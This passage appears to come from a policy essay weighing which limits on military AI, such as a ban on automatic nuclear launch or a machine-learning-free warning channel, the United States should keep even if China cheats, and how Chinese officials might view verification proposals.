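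| Limit | What China could gain by secretly breaking it | Should the United States keep to it anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic nuclear launch | Very little, since a secret system deters nobody | Yes |
| One warning channel free of machine learning | Perhaps a few minutes of warning | Yes |
| No attacks on nuclear command networks | An advantage in a first strike | Only with good detection |
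| A halt to frontier models | Possibly a large lead in AI | No |

The case for automated launch is weak for a country with submarines at sea, so the United States would lose almost nothing by renouncing it, whatever China did. If China secretly built such a system, the danger to Americans would come from a malfunction, and building an American system would add a second risk of malfunction without reducing the first.

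These limits would also do little to slow American AI companies, because keeping a program away from launch orders does not reduce the number of chips in data centres. Bessent made a similar point about Shenzhen when he said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Scharre and Depp judge that nuclear AI is a low priority at the Pentagon, which suggests that the military would give up little that it had planned to have soon.

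The sceptics are more convincing about broad promises. If American officers took Bessent's first version seriously, they would need a person to approve every interception of an incoming missile. China could ignore the rule and have faster defences in a war over Taiwan. A narrow promise about nuclear launches avoids this problem but leaves out the conventional and cyber operations that seem more likely to start a nuclear crisis.

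The Chinese government sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance, and argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for more of them. Chinese officials would see an American proposal to verify computing power as a disguised form of the chip controls. They would probably find a hotline or a ban on automatic launch easier to accept, because neither would require revealing how many chips China has.
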